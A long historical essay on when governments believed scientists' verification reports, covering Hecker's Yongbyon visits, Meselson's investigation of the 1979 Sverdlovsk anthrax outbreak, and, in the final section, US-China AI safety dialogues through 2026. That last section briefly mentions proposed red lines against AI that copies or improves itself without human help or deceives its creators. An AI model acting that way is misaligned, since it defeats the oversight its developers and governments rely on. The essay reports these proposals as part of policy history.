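- **Density.** The director of the complex, Ri Hong Sop, gave it as 15 to 16 grams per cubic centimetre and immediately added that the metal was an alloy. This was the right figure for plutonium with a little gallium or aluminium in it, which makes the metal easier to cast.
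- **Weight.** Hecker asked to hold the jar, in a glove, and found it reasonably heavy.
- **Heat.** Plutonium warms itself through its own radioactivity. The jar was slightly warm, while everything else in the unheated building was cold.
- **Radiation.** When he asked someone to check his gloves for contamination, the technician switched on what looked like a Geiger counter, and it went off at once. It settled down after the staff took the jars away.

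The numbers are fairly consistent. Hecker estimated that the funnel was about an inch and a half high, two inches wide at the bottom and one at the top, with walls an eighth of an inch thick. That is roughly 14 cubic centimetres of metal, which would weigh 210 to 224 grams at the density Ri gave. The same funnel in lead would weigh about 160 grams. But instead of weighing the funnel, Hecker felt it through a thick glass jar, and nobody can tell 200 grams of one metal from 160 grams of another that way.

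He told his hosts that everything he had seen was consistent with plutonium but that he could not be certain. The Geiger counter showed only that something in the box was radioactive. Even if it was plutonium, he said, he could not tell whether it came from the 8,000 rods or from an earlier batch. Ri replied that of course he couldn't without knowing the ratio of americium to plutonium-241. Ri was right, because plutonium-241 slowly decays into americium, so the ratio shows how long ago the metal was purified. His quick answer was evidence that his staff were competent, but weaker evidence of what was in the jar.

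Hecker told the Senate that a few fairly simple tests would have identified the metal. A germanium detector like the one Cochran's team took aboard the *Slava* could probably have done so in minutes. An inspector with the right equipment would have learned more in that room than Hecker did, regardless of reputation.

### "You have seen our deterrent"

Back in Pyongyang, officials told Hecker several times that he had now seen their "deterrent". He disagreed, explaining that a country with a deterrent must at least be able to make plutonium metal, build a nuclear device from it, and fit the device to a missile or another delivery system. He thought they had made a good case that they could make the metal, but he had seen no facilities and met no specialists for the other two steps.

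The officials suggested that he could judge from the quality of the people at Yongbyon. He said he absolutely could not, because he had seen good reactor physics and good chemical engineering, but a bomb also takes high explosives, a lot of computation and much more metallurgy. On his last morning he asked to meet someone who could talk about weapons design. By dinner they had told him there was not enough time to arrange it.

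Hecker then went through his conclusions with Kim Gye Gwan over the closing dinner, so that nothing he said in Washington would come as a surprise. Kim seemed disappointed that Hecker could not be more definite, but told him to report what he had just said, adding nothing and leaving nothing out.

Hecker kept what he had found separate from what he thought a government should assume. In a talk that February, he said North Korea had "most likely" extracted the plutonium. By December, he wrote in slides for a talk at another American weapons laboratory that "we must assume" it had at least one crude device and could make six or eight more (*The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, Hecker 2004). He had seen no new evidence of a bomb. It makes sense for a government to plan for a weapon that no witness can confirm, because waiting for proof may mean finding out too late, but it would have been wrong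 for Hecker to tell the Senate that he had seen signs of one.

North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. By 2010 Hecker was writing without qualification that the metal in the jar was plutonium from the stored rods, and that the test had used plutonium from those same rods.

### The Senate and the Chinese weapons specialists

Hecker briefed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee behind closed doors on 20 January 2004 and testified in public the next morning. Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, said members of both parties had found the closed session one of the most informative the committee had ever held. He said he was impressed by Hecker's "absolute insistence that you would state only what you knew". Hecker also briefed the State Department, other parts of the executive branch and two House committees.

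His expertise sometimes forced him to say less than other people could. He never told the senators in public how many bombs 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium would make, because the figure was classified when it came from someone at Los Alamos. Instead he read out an estimate of five or six from a Congressional Research Service report. He explained that other people were free to make the calculation, and Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman, added that those people "don't know what they're talking about."

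Senator Sam Brownback praised the testimony but thought it left gaps. He said a senior North Korean defector had told him that the country never stopped trying to develop nuclear weapons after the 1994 deal. Hecker himself warned that his visit had revealed little about places he had not seen. He thought inspectors could verify what happened to the plutonium at Yongbyon, but that finding a hidden uranium plant would be almost impossible without North Korean help.

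He had stopped in Beijing on his way home for a conference organised by a programme of the China Academy of Engineering Physics. He had known China's nuclear weapons specialists since visiting their laboratory in 1994. According to Hinge Points' *2004*, a page that accompanies his book on North Korea, he spoke at the conference about the role scientists could play in ending the crisis and asked the Chinese experts how sophisticated they thought North Korea's nuclear programme was, but did not describe his visit in any detail. He discussed the programme with them again after each of his later trips.

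Hecker's December slides included a separate estimate by three specialists from the academy. They thought the 8,000 rods contained at most 14 kilograms of plutonium, about half the American figure, because they assumed the reactor had run less intensively. They wrote before there was any evidence that North Korea had reprocessed the rods, but still believed it could build a crude bomb. They were less worried about uranium. They wrote that a pilot enrichment plant would need at least 2,000 centrifuges and take several years.

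### Cut pipes and a disputed 30 kilograms

Hecker returned to Yongbyon in August 2007 and February 2008. By the second visit, North Korea had agreed to disable the complex in return for fuel oil and political concessions, and American technicians were there supervising the work. Luse and Joel Wit, a former State Department official, went with him on that visit, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008) includes his report on it.

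Yongbyon's staff had listed 12 steps and finished 10. The Americans, using a slightly different list, counted 8 of 11 as finished. Hecker saw sections of cooling pipe lying on the ground outside the reactor and an empty shell where the cooling tower's wooden interior had been. Workers had taken apart seven furnaces in the fuel plant, and his hosts let him photograph the results. Visitors could check this work much more easily than they could judge a jar of metal, because cut pipes are visible to anyone.

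The main unfinished step was unloading the reactor's 8,000 fuel rods. The staff had begun by removing 80 a day but slowed to 30 because, they said, the other countries were late with their side of the bargain. They had removed 1,440, and at the slower rate the rest would take until late September. Radiation detectors from Los Alamos monitored the unloading from a distance. Hecker thought the measures were serious but reversible, since North Korea had kept all the equipment. He estimated it could restart everything in 6 to 12 months.

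Officials also told him they had declared 30 kilograms of separated plutonium to Washington. He said his own estimate was 40 to 50 kilograms. He thought the smaller figure was plausible, but inspectors would need operating records, parts of the reactor and samples of the waste to confirm it. His visits could do little to settle the question, because his estimate depended on how hard the reactor had run in years when he was not there.

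### Two thousand centrifuges

On Hecker's first trip, Kim Gye Gwan flatly denied the American accusation about uranium, saying that North Korea had no enrichment programme, equipment or technical expertise. Lewis offered him a way out by suggesting that the country might have some equipment without having a "programme", but Kim did not take it. Hecker reported the denial to the Senate and said he could not substantiate it. In 2008 North Korean officials told him that the issue was closed. American experts had inspected some suspicious aluminium tubes at a missile factory, and the officials said this proved there was no enrichment programme. They replied "that's your story" when Hecker asked about reports that A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who had sold enrichment technology abroad, had supplied North Korea with centrifuges.

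In April 2009 North Korea left the talks, expelled the inspectors again and announced that it would build its own modern reactor and make the fuel for it. It tested a second bomb the next month. Hecker asked to see the enrichment technology, and on 12 November 2010 he went back to Yongbyon with Lewis and Robert Carlin, another Stanford colleague.

Hecker (2010), in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, describes seeing more than a thousand centrifuges from an observation deck, in two clean, modern halls. Centrifuges are fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Hecker had expected only a few small groups of them. The chief process engineer said there were 2,000, in six linked groups called cascades, with an annual capacity of 8,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment. He also said they were already producing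 low-enriched uranium for the new reactor. He had told the visitors at the outset that his staff did not want to show them the plant, but that their superiors had ordered it. The staff hurried the visitors through and answered as few questions as they could.

Hecker could confirm that the halls existed and were full of what looked like centrifuges, but not that the machines were running. His guides rushed him past the control room displays before he could work out what the numbers on them meant. When he asked again whether the plant was operating, they gave an emphatic yes, and he wrote only that what he saw did not contradict this.

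The claimed capacity also suggested a more advanced design. It comes to four units per centrifuge, while Iran's older machines were managing about one each at the time. The engineer said that the spinning parts contained iron, which suggested steel rotors, as used in more advanced designs. His statements about the capacity and the iron are consistent, but neither confirms the other independently because he made both.

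If the claims were true, the plant could make about two tonnes of reactor fuel a year. It could instead make up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for bombs if its cascades were rearranged.

Hecker had visited the same building in February 2008 to verify that workers had removed the equipment for making metal fuel rods. His report was accurate, but the North Koreans then used the space for centrifuges. They said they had begun in April 2009, which would have left about nineteen months to build the cascades. Iran had needed about 20 years to buy, build and run cascades on this scale. It is very hard to believe that a country with no equipment or expertise in early 2008 could have done it by late 2010. Hecker thought the work had probably begun in the 1970s or 1980s and sped up through dealings with Khan in the 1990s. If so, North Korea's denials in 2004 and 2008 were both false.

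Hecker's slides of December 2004 called it almost certain that North Korea was pursuing uranium enrichment. But like most other analysts, he had badly underestimated its progress. Hecker (2010) wrote in December of that year that North Korea's admission did not surprise him, but the size and sophistication of the plant stunned him.

### How much the visits were worth

The North Koreans chose what Hecker saw. In 2004 they gave him a close look at their plutonium work and denied having anything else. In 2010 they showed him a centrifuge plant that nobody outside the country had spotted, although it stood in the middle of a site that satellites photographed regularly. Because a tour can show that a plant exists but can't rule out others, his greatest worry was that a second plant somewhere else was making uranium for bombs.

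Hecker's hosts also used him to send a message. Lugar thought they had invited the group in 2004 to show Washington that they had a deterrent it should take seriously, and Kim told the visitors that time was not on the American side because the arsenal could grow. Hecker publicly reported that North Korea probably had the plutonium, but also that he had seen no bomb and that the big reactor was a ruin, which Kim had presumably not wanted to advertise. A less careful visitor might have called the contents of the jar a deterrent, as the North Koreans did. Refusing to visit would have kept the threat out of the news, but Washington would have known less about North Korea's nuclear program.

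How Washington used the reports is less clear. At the 2004 hearing, Biden complained that the Bush administration had held only three meetings with North Korea in three years. He said that at the latest talks, officials from the two countries had spoken directly for a total of 40 minutes, less time than Hecker's group had just spent in serious discussion. Because those meetings took place before Hecker's visit, his complaint suggests the administration was reluctant to negotiate but doesn't show that it disregarded Hecker's findings. In June 2004 the administration offered a new proposal, and North Korea then withdrew from further talks.

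The 2008 report gives clearer evidence that good information was not enough. Hecker urged all the parties to finish disabling the plants first and argue about the plutonium declaration later. Luse confirmed with the State Department that promised oil was arriving late, as the North Koreans had complained. Washington would not make the political concessions without a complete declaration. Within about a year the deal had collapsed, and by 2010 North Korean officials had told Hecker that they had reprocessed the rods from the reactor and given the plutonium to the military.

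Hecker's knowledge of plutonium gave him no special insight into what Kim Jong Il wanted, and his judgements about intentions have held up less well than his observations. In 2008 he concluded that the leadership had decided to give up plutonium production for good if the other countries kept their promises. Those countries did not fully keep them, so nobody can say whether he was right. In 2010 he thought the new facilities looked designed mainly for civilian power, though he warned that North Korea could easily convert them.

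### What others have seen since

The IAEA has had no access to North Korea since 2009 and relies on satellite images and published information, which now strongly suggest that the country's nuclear work is for weapons. The reactor that Hecker saw running in 2004 still produces plutonium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) tracked a new reprocessing campaign through signs of steam generation and estimated that it yielded four to six kilograms of plutonium. In 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported a rapid increase in the reactor's operations and more activity at the reprocessing plant and the light-water reactor, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The light-water reactor was a hole in the ground with a concrete foundation when Hecker saw it.

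The uranium programme has grown much more. North Korea first revealed an enrichment plant to the public in September 2024, almost fourteen years after showing one to Hecker. In June 2026 Kim Jong Un visited a new plant, and CBS News' *North Korea announces opening of new nuclear facility* (2026) reported that state media photographs appeared to show a large centrifuge hall. Kim said his country's capacity to make weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years, according to the North Korea Times.

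The IAEA located the new plant by comparing those photographs with satellite images. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026) reports that it is a two-storey building at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades. If each is as large as the six cascades of 2010, the plant could hold more than 9,000 centrifuges. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* reports that the agency also saw signs that an annex to another plant, at Kangson near Pyongyang, began operating in January 2026. These findings justify Hecker's fear of further plants, but they do not prove that a second one already existed in 2010.

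Satellite images did not replace seeing inside the buildings. The agency needed North Korea's own photographs to identify the new hall, and the government had chosen which ones to publish. It had also chosen which corridors Hecker could walk down, but he could at least ask questions and pick a canister. According to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026), Grossi said in November 2026 that North Korea was extending its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon, evidently the one Hecker had seen. He said the new part had looked complete from outside by late October, but satellites cannot count the centrifuges inside it.

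## Why governments believed these scientists, and when they did not

Hecker's reports from Yongbyon impressed senators of both parties, but it is hard to identify an American decision that they changed. A hostile government could have several reasons to believe a scientist from the other side, and in most of these episodes it had more than one.

Competence is the simplest reason for trust. Specialists can test each other in conversation, as Hecker and the Yongbyon engineers did over plutonium alloys and americium. But a competent person can still lie. Reputation gives some protection, since people at home may never again listen to a scientist who vouches for something false. People also tend to believe someone who speaks against his own interest, as Bethe did when he presented the cavern theory in 1959 and as the Livermore analyst did when he testified about Soviet tests in 1987.

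Other explanations have less to do with the scientists themselves. If the data are available, a sceptic can redo the calculation and need not care who collected them. A leader may have wanted the result and overruled the people who objected, as Gorbachev did before the measurement on the *Slava*. Money explains part of the cooperation between weapons laboratories in the 1990s. Some audiences, such as members of Congress who supported a test ban, already hoped to hear what the scientists told them.

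### Expert communities and the leader's ear

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known general account in 1992, in the journal *International Organization*. He called groups like these "epistemic communities". Their members have recognised expertise, agree on what causes what and on how to judge evidence, and share a policy aim. A government turns to them when it faces a technical problem it does not understand. In the same issue, Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear arms control. He argued that American specialists worked out the theory of arms control around 1960, won over their own government and then spread the theory to Moscow, where it helped to produce the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

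The idea fits the missile defence talks fairly well, but it fits the Geneva seismologists of 1959 badly, because they shared a science and still divided by nationality. The shared policy aim is also a reason to trust the experts less, since people who want the same treaty may be less critical of each other's evidence.

Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, looked instead at how the government receiving the advice was organised. He found that supporters of disarmament in several countries had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence in the 1980s. After 1989 they could campaign much more freely in Moscow but achieved less. In a centralised state few people can reach the leader, but a scientist who does has hardly anyone else to persuade. Once parliaments, ministries and newspapers have a say, access is easier but each person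 has less influence.

Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, adds that Soviet leaders' respect for scientists gave them privileged access, while American scientists had to compete with other groups. He also lists other causes, including rough nuclear parity, the cost of the arms race and Soviet memories of the Second World War. He quotes Jeremy Stone's advice in Moscow in April 1985 that if both sides cut their offensive missiles, missile defence would lose its political support in the United States. Stone was advising on how to influence American voters and Congress, because no scientist could settle the matter in Washington by persuading one person.

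Velikhov's handling of the seismic stations best supports Evangelista's argument. The laboratory cooperation of the 1990s fits it less well because it grew fastest after the Soviet state had collapsed, though by then the Russian institutes needed money. The argument explains why scientists had influence, but influential scientists can be wrong. A centralised state can also hide things from its own experts and their foreign friends.

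### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock. People usually catch it through the skin, and more rarely by eating infected meat or inhaling the bacterium's spores. Sverdlovsk had a military microbiology laboratory, Compound 19. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned germ weapons but had no system for checking compliance.

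When rumours of an accident reached the West, American intelligence went back over its satellite images and intercepts and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, as Wampler and Blanton (2001) recount in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*. Moscow replied in March 1980 that people had eaten meat from sick animals.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long argued for a ban on biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He had good reasons to doubt the agency's explanation that a cloud of spores had caused the outbreak. Textbooks said that people fell ill five to seven days after exposure, he recalls in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, but new cases had appeared for six weeks. Bad meat kept in refrigerators could account for the late cases more easily than a cloud that blows past in hours. The CIA's analysts supposed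 that people had also eaten cattle infected by the cloud. Meselson saw no evidence of intestinal anthrax in their reports, which made him distrust their sources, mostly second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors. He also noticed that four villages with sick animals lay in a straight line, and thought a highway might explain this.

His doubts also grew because an American physicist who had worked in Sverdlovsk that spring had noticed nothing unusual, and because the same intelligence agencies were accusing Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Investigators, including Meselson, later found that charge unsubstantiated.

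Meselson asked to visit Sverdlovsk. In August 1986 the Soviet government invited him to Moscow instead and paid for the trip. He spent three days with four physicians who had dealt with the outbreak, and they said they had orders to give him everything he wanted. *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986) records their account. A plant near the city had failed to sterilise 29 tons of animal feed made from slaughterhouse waste. Farm animals ate it, their owners sold the meat privately, and 96 people fell ill, 64 of whom died. One of the doctors projected 14 colour photographs from autopsies, which showed bleeding in the intestines. He said the inner surface of the lungs was free of bleeding in every case.

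Meselson was careful at first. He told American diplomats that he had "no way of knowing" whether the story was true, though it seemed consistent, according to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *Visit to Moscow of Professor Matthew Meselson* (1986). When he asked how he could see the suspect laboratory, the deputy health minister, Pyotr Burgasov, said it was outside his jurisdiction. Meselson noted in his own memo that he was not a specialist in the relevant fields, and offered to bring people who were. The State Department complained that he had not pursued "tough questions", although the embassy had asked Washington during his visit to suggest some.

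In April 1988 three Soviet doctors presented their account of the Sverdlovsk outbreak to more than 200 medical and arms control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge. Meselson, by then less cautious, called the account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks in his paper *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988). He wrote that further Soviet documents could remove any remaining reasonable doubt that the outbreak was natural. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation, although the CIA had titled its report on the doctors' visit "The Deception Continues".

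### What misled Meselson

The Soviet account was false about the cause of the outbreak, but much of the rest held up later, including the death toll, the dates and the cluster of cases at a ceramics factory. The American version had mistakes that an outsider could catch. Some early reports put the deaths at about a thousand, and a CIA memorandum claimed that the Soviets had used military forces almost exclusively to deal with the outbreak, when they had left the medical work to civilians. So the Soviet doctors were often more accurate than the CIA on the details that Meselson could check.

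The autopsy photographs may well have been genuine too. Inhaled spores usually do not multiply in the lungs. They travel to lymph nodes in the chest, and the bacteria and their toxin then spread in the blood throughout the body, including to the intestines. Clean lungs and bleeding intestines are therefore weak evidence against inhalation. The damage that would have settled the question was in the space between the lungs, and Meselson did not see slides of that area until 1992.

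He also had no map. The doctors told him that about 70 percent of the patients lived in the southern half of the city, but not where each person had been on any particular day.

His mistake about timing came from the textbook figure, which was based on very few human cases, and not from Soviet deception. Experiments on monkeys in the 1950s and 1960s had already shown that spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks before they cause illness.

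People in Sverdlovsk had known from the start that the meat story was false. Viktor Romanenko, a local public health researcher, says in NWA Online's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought* that he and his colleagues all understood it was "utter nonsense". They still spent months seizing and testing meat, and KGB agents took the medical records from his office. Meselson thinks the lie began with the staff of Compound 19, who had reason to hide from Moscow what they had done. If so, some of the doctors he met may have believed what they told him. One of the four doctors, Olga Yampolskaya, later worked with him on the study that disproved the meat story.

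### What his team found in 1992 and 1993

The Soviet Union had dissolved by the time Meselson reached Sverdlovsk. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief in 1979, told President Bush in February 1992 that the outbreak came from a military accident. Meselson's team arrived that June and returned in August 1993. Their local contact, a physicist, had warned them to bring written permission from Moscow because people in the city still felt bound by the 1979 prohibitions.

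Two local pathologists, Abramova and Grinberg, had kept notes on 42 autopsies and had concluded on their own that the victims had inhaled the spores. In 1992 the son of the Moscow professor who had shown the autopsy photographs lent Meselson two boxes of slides and said his father had not made the slides in one of them. Abramova and Grinberg (1992) wrote to Meselson that practically all the slides in that box were theirs.

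The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but a member of parliament obtained a list of 68 dead, which the government had compiled from KGB files in order to compensate the families. Jeanne Guillemin, a medical anthropologist married to Meselson, directed interviews with relatives and survivors. The most useful question was where each patient had been during the day.

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) plotted 66 patients on a satellite photograph. Sixty had worked, lived or attended military classes in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had been going to reserve training next to the compound, and the training had begun on Monday 2 April. The six villages with animal anthrax lay along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. City airport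 records showed that the wind blew in that direction for most of 2 April, but in under 2 percent of the readings for the rest of the month.

The meat story also required animals to fall ill before people did, but the earliest animal case with a documented diagnosis was on 5 April, a day after the first patient fell ill.

The team then estimated how many spores had escaped. At the factory's pipe shop, nearly three kilometres downwind, about 2 percent of the workers had died. Using a lethal dose for humans estimated by the Pentagon, and the variation in susceptibility measured in monkeys, they calculated the dose that would kill 2 percent of people:

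8,000 × 10^(−2.05/0.7) ≈ 9 spores

Here 8,000 spores is the dose that kills half of those exposed, 0.7 describes how much people differ in susceptibility, and −2.05 is the point on the bell curve that cuts off the lowest 2 percent. A model of the drifting cloud then gave an estimated release of about four billion spores, or a few milligrams. Less favourable assumptions raised the estimate to nearly a gram.

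American specialists did not accept the estimate. The Defense Intelligence Agency had put the release at up to ten kilograms, and William Patrick, a veteran of the old American programme, said he and his colleagues "hooted" at Meselson's figure. The amount matters because a gram could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allows, while kilograms would mean weapons production. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, said Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes workers removing a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and running the machines for hours without a new one. That sounds more like production than research, but the size of the release remains uncertain.

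The argument in Russia continued after Yeltsin's admission. The head of his own disarmament committee soon cast doubt on the admission, and in 1998 a Russian general was still denying that the laboratory was to blame. The general said that experts had found four strains of anthrax, though the Soviet doctors had told Meselson in 1986 that there was only one. Officials who disputed the admission had no good answer to the map.

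Meselson seems to have been honest throughout, and he did more than anyone to correct his own mistake. But for years his honesty helped make a false story credible. Although he could question the doctors for three days, they decided which photographs and figures he would see.

The Soviet state hid the weapons programme from most of its own officials as well. Wellerstein (2012) reports in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* that only about four people at the top knew the full story under Gorbachev. Meselson says a Soviet diplomat once asked him for the map coordinates of Compound 19, because the defence ministry would not give them to the foreign ministry.

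The American officials who disbelieved him were right about the cause of the anthrax outbreak. But their general suspicion of Moscow, which helped them there, misled them about yellow rain and the size of Soviet nuclear tests.

### The explanations compared

In the table, "yes" means that a factor was clearly present, whether or not anyone believed the scientists.

| Case | Competence | Reputation at stake | Spoke against own side or host | Data others could recheck | Host government's backing | Money | Willing audience | Result |
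|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva seismologists, 1959 | Yes | Yes | Bethe did | Partly | – | No | No | No agreement |
| Missile defence talks, 1964–72 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes, an argument | Unclear | No | Partly | Treaty, for several reasons |
| Seismometers in Kazakhstan, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | In the House | House persuaded, administration not |
| Krasnoyarsk radar visit, 1987 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes, photographs | Yes | No | Partly | American demand unchanged |
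| Size of Soviet tests, 1988–90 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Increasingly | Accusation softened, treaty ratified |
| Warhead on the *Slava*, 1989 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | US Navy unmoved |
| Plutonium accounting, from 1994 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Equipment installed |
| Sarov's measuring device, 2009 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Fading | Yes | No | Never used |
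| Yongbyon, 2004 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Senators persuaded, little visible effect on policy |
| Sverdlovsk account, 1986–89 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Travel costs | Some scientists | Officials rightly unpersuaded |

Competence and reputation cannot explain why governments believed scientists in some cases and not in others, because both were present in almost every case. A record of independence cannot explain it either, since Meselson contradicted his own government as openly as Cochran, who was right. The host's backing got people access, but it did so for false stories as well as true ones. Money mattered in the laboratories but hardly anywhere else, and it did not save the Sarov device.

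The main difference between the sound findings and the unsound one was whether others could recheck the data. Hecker is a partial exception because he was right about the plutonium without bringing home any data, though he claimed very little.

Whether a government acted depended more on whether it wanted the answer than on how good the science was. The measurement on the *Slava* was good physics, but the US Navy did not want it. Ten cases are too few to prove any of this, especially when so many factors occur together.

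### Scientists, officials and legislators

Other scientists mostly judged the data, as they did in the dispute over Soviet yields. When the data were missing, they judged whether a story made sense, and at the 1988 meetings this misled them. Even then, several who attended thought the Soviet doctors had made a plausible case that still needed more evidence. Some scientists had also made up their minds in advance. The Federation of American Scientists, which Meselson had just finished chairing, introduced his article by calling the evidence for the American accusations "largely discredited".

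Officials had satellites, intercepts and informants, so a visiting scientist was one source among many. They also had policies to defend. Outsiders often cannot tell from public statements whether an official rejects a finding or accepts it but dislikes its policy implications. The public argument over the Krasnoyarsk radar, for instance, contained no hint of what the CIA had concluded.

Legislators mostly went by who the witness was and the fact that access had been gained, as the House did with the seismogram from Kazakhstan. This makes legislatures the easiest audience to reach and perhaps the easiest to mislead. They also have the least control over what happens next, as the fate of the House's test ban amendment showed. There is no sign that Meselson's testimony influenced the Senate.

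### Who wrote the history

Much of the evidence for all of these episodes comes from participants, who remember their successes fondly. Meselson now says that in his 1988 article he was only reporting what the Soviet doctors had told him, and that readers mistook this for his own view. Most of the article does summarise their account, but he also judged it plausible himself. In the same interview he dates his team's trips to 1990 and 1991, two years too early. He was 94, and the error matters little by itself, but other stories in this history rest on one old man's memory, with no documents to check it against.

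The accounts also cover the American side better than the Soviet side. Amramina interviewed 23 American earth scientists and only 11 Russian ones. The Americans agreed readily, while several Russians said they were too busy or sent her to a colleague. Some of the most important Soviet participants had died without leaving papers to an archive. The sources on the Soviet biological programme are worse. Wellerstein describes them as a mixture of American intelligence reports, accounts from former participants who may not want to tell the truth, and occasional documents that may not be genuine.

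Claims of credit need the same caution. In his 1972 report on Pugwash, Millionshchikov also credited its proposals with the Biological Weapons Convention. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Soviet government was then beginning a massive expansion of its germ weapons programme.

Failed contacts between scientists mostly go unreported. The Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Chronology* lists many letters about a visit, from 1983 on. The first plan collapsed when Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, and a Soviet official turned down another in May 1986. These failures are on record because Meselson eventually succeeded and kept his papers. Many other scientists must have written similar letters, received no answer and never told anyone. The known cases therefore probably make personal contact look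 more effective than it was.

### Conditions for believing a scientist's report

A good reputation and a record of independence help a scientist gain access and a hearing, but they should count for little beyond that. The evidence best supports the following conditions, listed from most to least supported.

1. Specialists who distrust the scientist can get the underlying data and redo the work. If they cannot, the report is a reason to investigate further, however good the scientist.
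2. Some of the evidence comes from a source the host does not control. In Sverdlovsk this meant weather records and victims' families, and in Kazakhstan it meant distant seismometers.
3. The visitor chooses part of what to examine after the host has finished preparing. Hecker picked a canister. Meselson, in Moscow, could pick only his questions.
4. The scientist claims no more than the visit could show, and names the other explanations that remain open. Hecker did this about the metal in the jar, and the congressmen at Krasnoyarsk did not.
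5. The host's own staff can contradict the official story without being punished for it. Someone on the spot usually knows the truth.
6. The scientist's expertise covers the point on which the host could cheat. A distinguished career in a neighbouring field is not enough.
7. Officials who can act on the answer want it, and have agreed beforehand how to measure it, as both governments did for the two nuclear tests of 1988. Without this, even a correct report is likely to sit in a drawer.

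## Contacts between American and Chinese AI scientists up to December 2026

American and Chinese scientists have met since 2023 to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, and in 2026 their governments resumed official talks on the subject. But neither government has announced any joint measurement on the other's territory like the one seismologists began in Kazakhstan in 1986.

### The scientists' meetings

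The best-known unofficial contacts are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The organisers, IDAIS, list meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025. The signatories named in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Hinton and Bengio work in Canada, so the meetings connect Chinese scientists with Western scientists more than with Americans specifically.

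In Beijing the scientists recommended "red lines" for developers, such as not building AI that can copy or improve itself without human help, or deceive its creators. In Venice they turned to enforcement. Their statement, published as Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would make developers show their own governments that their systems will not cross the red lines. Countries could refuse market access to anyone who ignored global standards. That still leaves a rival government having to believe the other country's regulator. The Venice participants also suggested joint research on verification methods, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

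Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, convenes some of the other unofficial dialogues, according to his biography in Singer and Munga (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Participants usually keep such discussions private, so it is hard to know how many take place or what comes of them.

Scientists from both countries have also helped write reviews of the evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts and had an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries and three international bodies. China backed the report but the United States did not, as the newsletter writer equitablefutures (2026) complained in *Disappointed But Not Surprised*. Both countries had taken part in the interim version of May 2024. The report summarises existing research that readers can look up, so neither country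 had to trust the other's claims about hidden information.

### Official talks, led by economic officials

AI first came up at a summit between the American and Chinese presidents in 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping. Officials from the two countries held a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans would keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

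The next official dialogue took more than two years to arrange. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), a paper from Fudan University in China, asked whether the two sides could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation.

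On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Chinese state media said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, Associated Press, 2026). The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' regular trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

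Later that week Trump and Xi met in Washington and approved a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

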